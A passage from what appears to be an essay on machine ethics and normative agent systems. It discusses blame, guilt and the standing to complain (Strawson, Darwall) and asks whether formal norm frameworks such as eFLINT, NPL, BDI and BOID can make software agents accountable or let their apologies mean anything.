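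Alcaraz's judge for learning agents is similar. Both designs take their norms from several parties and let an auditor trace a decision back to those norms. But the designer still chooses the parties, turns their views into formal rules and decides how to rank them. If the designer leaves out the patient's neighbours, their complaints about a noisy robot won't affect its decisions.

### Blame, guilt and the standing to complain

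When you break a promise to a friend, you may owe an apology, the friend may resent what you did, and you may feel guilty. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that reactions like resentment and guilt are part of treating one another as responsible people. The friend can also demand an explanation, which a stranger usually cannot. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), illustrates this standing to make demands with the example of someone stepping on your foot. Your pain gives anyone a reason to want the foot moved, but you can also demand that the person move it.

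Formal systems can represent part of how people hold each other accountable. In the eFLINT auction, Bob owes the payment specifically to David, and another rule could give David alone the power to release him from it. Such rules determine who may complain, but they do not make a program answerable for what it did. If a company's payments agent fails to file a report, for example, the regulator will demand an explanation from the company.

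Blame depends on why somebody broke a rule. NPL's interpreter marks an obligation as unfulfilled whether the agent ignored it, forgot it or was unable to meet it. BDI agents store their intentions, so an investigator could check whether an agent planned the violation, and a sanction rule could exempt accidents. It would still be unclear whether the agent deserved the blame for a planned violation, since its designer may have set the priorities that led to it.

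Broersen lists emotion and understanding among the things that BOID does not model, and asks whether an agent must have feelings to be moral, because it could not otherwise attribute feelings to others. A designer could imitate the effects of guilt, for instance by raising the priority of making amends after each violation, and this may be enough for a payments agent.

Broersen leaves open whether we can build agents only for legal contexts, not ethical ones. In law, a customer who pays late with interest has usually settled the matter. A friend's apology, however, matters partly because it shows that they mind having let you down. If a program apologises for breaking a promise because a rule requires it, the apology is not evidence that the program minds.
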